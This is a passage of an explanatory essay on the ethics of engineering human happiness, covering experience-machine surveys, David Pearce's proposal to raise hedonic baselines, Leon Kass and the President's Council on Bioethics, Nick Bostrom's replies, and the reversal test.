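Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's machine life was much more enjoyable than his real one, so people who chose it might still have valued reality, but less than the extra pleasure. Rowland changed the story to make both lives equally happy and surveyed 81 people online. Seventy-three, or 90 percent, said Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the survey for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good, but Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

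A more serious difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. When the real life is no less pleasant, even someone nearly certain that hedonism is true has a reason to choose that life in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people are inclined to give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. The choices of De Brigard's students give a rough idea of the amount. Far more of them left the machine for Monaco than for prison, as one would expect of people who value both reality and pleasure.

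### The happiness pill

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven published the experiment most relevant to the dispute with Kass, which replaced the machine with a pill. They also offered people a pill that improves overall functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent chose pleasure when it came from a machine and 53 percent when it came from an "experience pill". Part of the increase may be because people are used to pills and not to tanks. But the experience pill also changes what they have to give up. Someone who takes it still lives in the world and sees it accurately, but her feelings no longer suit her situation.

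That is close to the choice the Council describes between pleasure and fitting emotion. The Council expects people to care about the difference, but about half of the participants did not care enough to refuse the pill. The experiment does not show that they were indifferent to whether their feelings fitted, since some may have thought that losing the fit was bad but that the pleasure outweighed it.

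People react very differently when happiness replaces everything else in life. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pleasure, like that of heroin, but no virtual world. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future to aim for. Some may have assumed that such a life would be boring, though the scenario excludes this, or may have judged whether it was admirable rather than whether it was good for those living it. Even so, the contrast suggests that people object much more to losing their activities and relationships than to feeling better while keeping them.

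Surveys can check claims about what people value, and both Nozick and Kass rest part of their case on such claims. Surveys cannot settle what is good for anyone, because a majority could be wrong about the value of reality, just as it could be wrong about the value of money. They can also show that irrelevant details sway people's answers, which is a reason to trust those answers less. Philosophers cannot avoid this problem by relying on their own judgment. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Guido Löhr reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases, as their answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

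### Pearce's reply and Kass's best answer

David Pearce, a British philosopher and transhumanist, wants to make everyone happier by genetic means. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) and later writing, he proposes that people's moods keep rising and falling with events, but at a much higher level, rather than staying at uniform bliss. People could then keep their projects, friends and most of their preferences, so the experience machine misrepresents his proposal. A novelist with a happier temperament would still have to write her novel, and would still be more pleased with a good chapter than a bad one.

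This is a good reply to Nozick's three reasons for refusing, because Pearce's novelist does things, has a character and lives in the same world as everyone else. It also answers the baseball example, since she has the activity along with the pleasure. It does not, however, meet Nozick's later demand that happiness should fit the life it accompanies. If she feels wonderful after a bad chapter and even better after a good one, her feelings reflect the difference in quality, but she may still be too happy about the bad one.

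Kass's best answer is that a device can come between a person and the world without replacing it. He worries that drugs would leave all our encounters "mediated, filtered, and altered". He grants that telephones and the internet also stand between people and the world, but says that we can see how they affect us and can in principle walk away. A change in the brain is harder to notice, because the person judges its effects with the same altered mind. He adds that if people come to regard the change as normal, they will have forgotten what they lost. Nozick's tank has an advantage here over a permanent change of temperament, because its customers come out every two years and can compare the two lives.

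This is a strong reason to prefer changes that people can reverse. A gloomy woman who takes a drug for a year and then stops will have lived both ways, so she can compare them better than someone who has never taken the drug.

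## Raising everyone's level of happiness: Pearce, Bostrom and the replies to Kass

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals, and predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will achieve this over roughly the next thousand years. He hopes that everyone will one day be born with an altered temperament. Someone born this way could never compare that temperament with another.

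Pearce would change genes because better circumstances rarely make people happier for long. Lottery winners and newlyweds tend to drift back to their hedonic baseline, the level of mood to which a person returns after good and bad events. He attributes this to feedback mechanisms in the brain, which evolved because discontent helped our ancestors pass on their genes, however bad it was for them. A few people have a very high baseline without being manic, and he would like everyone's to be at least that high. Until gene therapy is ready, he would rely on better drugs. He is encouraged by iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug of the early 1950s. After a few weeks on it, many patients at an American sanatorium felt exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed.

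Pearce proposes what he calls "heritable gradients of bliss", in which people's moods would still rise and fall but even the lowest would be pleasant. In a well-known experiment, rats with electrodes in the brain's reward areas pressed a lever to stimulate themselves for days, ignoring food and sleep. Pearce would let people choose a similar life of uniform bliss, but he does not propose it. He adds that raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, usually makes people more eager to act and interested in more things.

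### Three ways to change a mood

Suppose we score a schoolteacher's feelings about five events, where zero is neutral and negative numbers are unpleasant. The table shows her scores today and after three changes.

| Event | Today | Baseline raised by 10 | Every feeling halved | Every feeling set to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother's death | −6 | 4 | −3 | 16 |
| A quarrel with a colleague | −2 | 8 | −1 | 16 |
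| An ordinary drive to work | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Dinner with friends | +3 | 13 | +1.5 | 16 |
| The birth of a grandchild | +6 | 16 | +3 | 16 |

Pearce's proposal would raise the baseline by 10. The ranking of events and the gaps between them stay the same. The quarrel still lowers her happiness by two points, so she has as much reason to make peace as before. This answers the worry that her feelings will stop depending on what happens to her. It also answers much of Kass's argument about aspiration, because she still feels better when she does well.

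Halving every feeling models the emotional blunting that some SSRI users report. The death still hurts, but the distance between the teacher's best and worst moments shrinks from 12 points to 6. She can learn less from her feelings about what matters, and the President's Council on Bioethics' fear that people will come to care shallowly has some force. Setting every feeling to 16 models soma, the drug in *Brave New World*, as the Council describes it. Nothing the teacher does or suffers affects how she feels, so the Council's objections about fitting emotion, learning and aspiration all apply.

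Pearce's change has a drawback that halving does not. At 4, the teacher feels better about her mother's death than she now feels about dinner with friends. A bioconservative can say that this is not grief, however far it falls below her usual mood. Such a pleasant feeling hardly fits the Council's wish for people "to feel joy at joyous events and sadness at sad ones".

Pearce could reply that grief is a fall in mood, whatever level it starts from. The teacher's mood drops six points, she misses her mother and she loses interest in her work. But Pearce cannot say that only differences between mood levels matter, because his case for changing anyone depends on zero being a real boundary, with suffering below it. If that boundary matters so much to how well her life goes, it is odd to say that it makes no difference to whether she grieves.

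A smaller rise would avoid most of this difficulty. If her baseline went up by 3, the death would be at −3, the quarrel at 1 and the birth at 9. The death would hurt as much as it does when every feeling is halved, but the gaps between the three events would stay the same. The rejoinder about grief is therefore much stronger against abolishing suffering than against making people happier. An anonymous academic comes close to this compromise in *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, a critique that Pearce published on his own website. It recommends abolishing unbearable suffering and despair but keeping milder pains, partly because some people sometimes want to be sad.

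### A woman who feels little pain

At least one person already lives with very little suffering. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, attracted her doctors' attention in her sixties when she needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery. Habib and colleagues described her case in the British Journal of Anaesthesia in 2019. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had not panicked even in a recent car accident. She was also forgetful, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled her skin burning.

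Cameron has a fairly common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also has a small deletion in a neighbouring gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained more anandamide than usual. In 2023 Mikaeili and colleagues reported that the deletion reduces the activity of FAAH. They also found changes in the activity of many other genes in her cells, including some connected with wound healing and mood.

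Her case shows that a person can work, raise a family and reach old age with hardly any pain or anxiety, but altering the same DNA might not do this for anyone else. Huggins and colleagues had already found in 2012 that a drug blocking the FAAH enzyme raised anandamide in people with arthritis of the knee but relieved their pain no better than a placebo.

Cameron is also an imperfect model for Pearce's plan. When she touches a hot stove, she seems to get no warning, but Pearce wants people to feel the warning as a drop in pleasure. Her zero scores mean she had no symptoms of anxiety or depression, which is different from being blissful. The scores also don't measure how she feels when someone she loves dies, which is what Pearce and the Council disagree about.

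### Kass on what nature gives us

Kass's more general reason for distrusting such changes is that they alter human nature. Michael Sandel, a Harvard philosopher and member of the Council, had made a similar objection in a 2002 paper for the Council, arguing that people who want to remake nature for their own purposes fail to appreciate the "giftedness" of life. Kass agrees that gratitude for what we did not make could make us more modest. But he points out that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, so we cannot use gratitude to decide which gifts to keep.

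Hauskeller (2011) defends Sandel in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* by distinguishing what is a gift from what is merely given. Malaria could then be given without being a gift. But we would still need to know what makes something a gift, which brings back Kass's difficulty.

Kass tries to solve this problem with a second meaning of "given", the mathematical sense of fixed and specified. In this sense, human beings are given as a particular kind of creature. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and Kass thinks that turning him into more than a man might do so too. But he adds that our given nature can guide us only if something in it is good, and he suggests the human life cycle, longing, love and friendship. The goodness of these things therefore gives us a reason to protect them, and the fact that nature supplied them adds little.

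This appeal to human nature does little to establish how cheerful people should be. Kass himself observes that some people are sanguine by nature and others melancholic. If a treatment gave a melancholy woman the temperament of her sanguine sister, she would acquire nothing foreign to human nature. The appeal is a stronger objection to Pearce, who wants to make people far happier than anyone alive today.

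Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent many years at Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce in the late 1990s. His *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers Kass by arguing that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned", citing cancer, malaria and dementia. This does not refute Kass, who had conceded the same point just before the passage that Bostrom quotes. Bostrom is more persuasive when he adds that human nature is also a source of murder, rape and racism. Kass can condemn these, since he wants to protect human nature only as it is at its best, or "as it could be perfected without ceasing to be itself". But that wording also allows any improvement that leaves us human, so Kass would have to show that a happier temperament would make us something else.

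### The contented cow

In his 2002 book, Kass predicted that once people had complete technical control of their own nature, "Promethean man will become a contented cow". He said the inevitable results were mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings". He gave some of his reasoning in his 2003 lecture, where he argued, following C. S. Lewis, that people who can change themselves but do not know what is good will be governed by whatever impulse they have. He also argued that because most people want much the same things, widespread use of the technology would make them more alike and less ambitious.

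Bostrom replies that the prediction is unsupported and that *Brave New World* is the wrong evidence for it. The rulers in Huxley's novel stunt their citizens rather than enhance them, engineering many to be less intelligent and conditioning nearly all not to want independence. In Reason's *On Human Dignity*, the journalist Ronald Bailey likewise concludes that the novel warns against tyranny, not technology.

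This is right about the novel, but Kass's fear does not require a tyrant. He thinks free people might choose easy contentment one by one, and that the result could be a society none of them would have chosen. Bostrom's better answer, in *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), is that nobody knows whether this would happen. He can imagine futures in which Kass's fears come true and others in which the opposite happens, and he says Kass has no theory or data to show which is more likely. The Council was more cautious than its chairman. *Beyond Therapy* says in its last chapter that the Council is pointing out possible hazards and "not making predictions".

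Bailey also reports Kass's complaint that transhumanists have no standard for judging whether a posthuman, a being with capacities far beyond ours, would be better than a human. Bailey answers that "better" is in the eye of the beholder. This is a poor defence, because it would also prevent Bailey from saying that Huxley's citizens are worse off than we are.

Bostrom also accuses bioconservatives, naming Kass first, of often wanting broad bans on enhancement. George Annas and two co-authors did propose treating all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity, which would rule out Pearce's plan. But the charge does not fit *Beyond Therapy*, whose final chapter proposes no ban and asks industry and the public to find ways to monitor and regulate these technologies. "Happy Souls" says that patients and their doctors can usually best decide in private whether to use a drug for mild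 melancholy. In 2002 the Council did call for a ban on cloning to produce children, but Bostrom does not regard cloning as a typical enhancement. Pearce suggests that future societies, rather than banning enhancement, may outlaw deliberately re-creating today's normal range of moods, because they will find it cruel.

### Can an engineered mood be dignified?

Kass fears that enhancement would cost people their dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as a moral status, the right of every person to basic respect, from dignity as a kind of excellence that some people have more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have both. Western societies extended full moral status to women and to people who were not white without taking it from anyone else, and they could extend it again. Posthumans might also be more admirable than we are. This rebuts the claim that only humans can have dignity,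 but it does not show that a person would keep her dignity if she changed her mood.

Bostrom takes up that question in *Dignity and Enhancement*, an essay commissioned by the Council. He borrows an account of dignity as excellence from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with composure, reserve and a calm that does not give way to circumstances. Bostrom agrees that soma, or living like the rat with the lever, would destroy this sort of dignity. But he thinks that someone with a strong, controlled passion for life could be more dignified than an average person on a typical day. He thinks it would be only slightly better if her passion came from her natural temperament or from overcoming her own faults rather than from a safe pill.

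He argues that a trait someone chooses may be more her own than one she was born with, as long as it lasts and fits the rest of her character. This is a good reply to Kass's claim that a person who takes a drug plays no part in how it changes her.

Bostrom accepts much of what the Council says about fitting emotion. He thinks an emotion has more dignity when something in the world deserves it, as an insult may deserve anger. But several responses may be equally appropriate, especially when it comes to general mood. Gloomy and cheerful people may each think their own mood is the one that fits the world, and Bostrom doubts that either group is right. If neither is, the Council cannot object to a higher baseline mood merely because it does not fit the facts.

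This does not justify feeling a mother's death at +4. Bostrom warns against becoming so well adjusted that we can no longer respond to life with "the full register of human emotion". If grief belongs to that register, Pearce's plan would remove part of it. On this point Bostrom is closer to the Council than to Pearce.

Charles Rubin, a political scientist, thinks Bostrom misused Kolnai. In his *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), Rubin points out that Kolnai valued the ability to endure what one gets without necessarily agreeing to it or liking it. Posthumans with complete control over themselves and their surroundings would have nothing to endure. They could choose to restrain themselves, but Rubin doubts many would. He compares them to people in rich countries, who could all exercise hard but mostly don't, now that machines do the heavy work.

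A higher baseline would not give anyone that much control. The schoolteacher would still lose her mother and quarrel with her colleagues without choosing to. But Rubin's argument does count against Pearce's full plan, because someone who finds even bereavement pleasant has little left to endure. Whether this is a serious loss depends on how much dignity matters. Few people would refuse an anaesthetic just to show fortitude, and Bostrom says that dignity is only one virtue among many.

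### The reversal test

In a 2006 article on status quo bias, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a test for objections to changing something in one direction. People who object should consider whether they would also object to changing it in the other direction. If they would, they should explain why the present level happens to be best. If they cannot, they may simply be attached to what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to intelligence, but it works for mood too. Hardly anyone thinks that people would be better off gloomier, so critics of raising everyone's baseline mood need to explain why the present level is best.

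Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good arguments for keeping the current level of happiness. Evolution may have set it for a reason, and changing it may be risky or costly. The evolutionary argument is weak for mood, since evolution favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not it makes anyone's life go well. Risk is a better argument, because a mistake in inherited genes could harm people who never agreed to the change.

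The Council could also say that it objects to the cause of the change, whether the change raises or lowers happiness. A drug that made a woman miserable for no reason would disconnect her feelings from her life just as much as one that made her happy for no reason. This position is consistent, and it passes the test for particular events, such as the death of Augustine's mother. But no event makes one baseline of happiness right for everyone, so the Council's standard does not explain why the present average should be best.

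Bostrom and Ord added a story to make the bias easier to see. In a version about mood, a pollutant in the water makes everyone gloomier, and people use gene therapy to permanently restore their old baseline. Years later the pollutant disappears, and they are about to become happier than anyone was before. Someone who would not put the pollutant back, but would have opposed the same gene therapy in a world with clean water, needs to explain the difference. By then, returning to the old mood might itself be disruptive. That would be a reason to move slowly in either direction, but it would not show that the old mood was better.

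### Less suffering or a better life?

Pearce and Bostrom both support enhancement, but they disagree about what makes it worthwhile. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he thinks reducing suffering is the overriding moral aim. A later preface to *The Hedonistic Imperative* says the book's ethical case rests partly on this view, though it also mentions maximising positive experience.

Strict negative utilitarianism counts only the schoolteacher's two negative feelings, which add up to 8 points of suffering. Raising her baseline by 10 would remove all of it, but so would soma, merely lifting both feelings to zero, or a painless death. Many people reject the view because of that last implication. If we instead add up her pleasure and pain, her five feelings total 1 today, 51 with the raised baseline and 80 on soma. By either method, soma does at least as well as Pearce's proposal to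 raise her baseline.

Pearce can still prefer gradients for a practical reason, since people who always felt the same would have no motive to look after themselves or anyone else. But this reason would disappear if machines looked after everyone, and Pearce imagines "robot-serviced descendants" who spend their lives in ecstasy about nothing in particular.

Bostrom considers a similar future in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which technology has solved every practical problem and people can alter their own minds as they like. He proposes five things that could still make life worth living: pleasure; rich experience, such as the appreciation of beauty; activity that people value for its own sake; purposes they set themselves, as players do in a game; and ties to other people and to traditions. Soma would give the schoolteacher only pleasure. On Bostrom's view she would have reason to refuse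 it even if robots met all her needs, because she would still want to enjoy her friends' company more than the drive to work.
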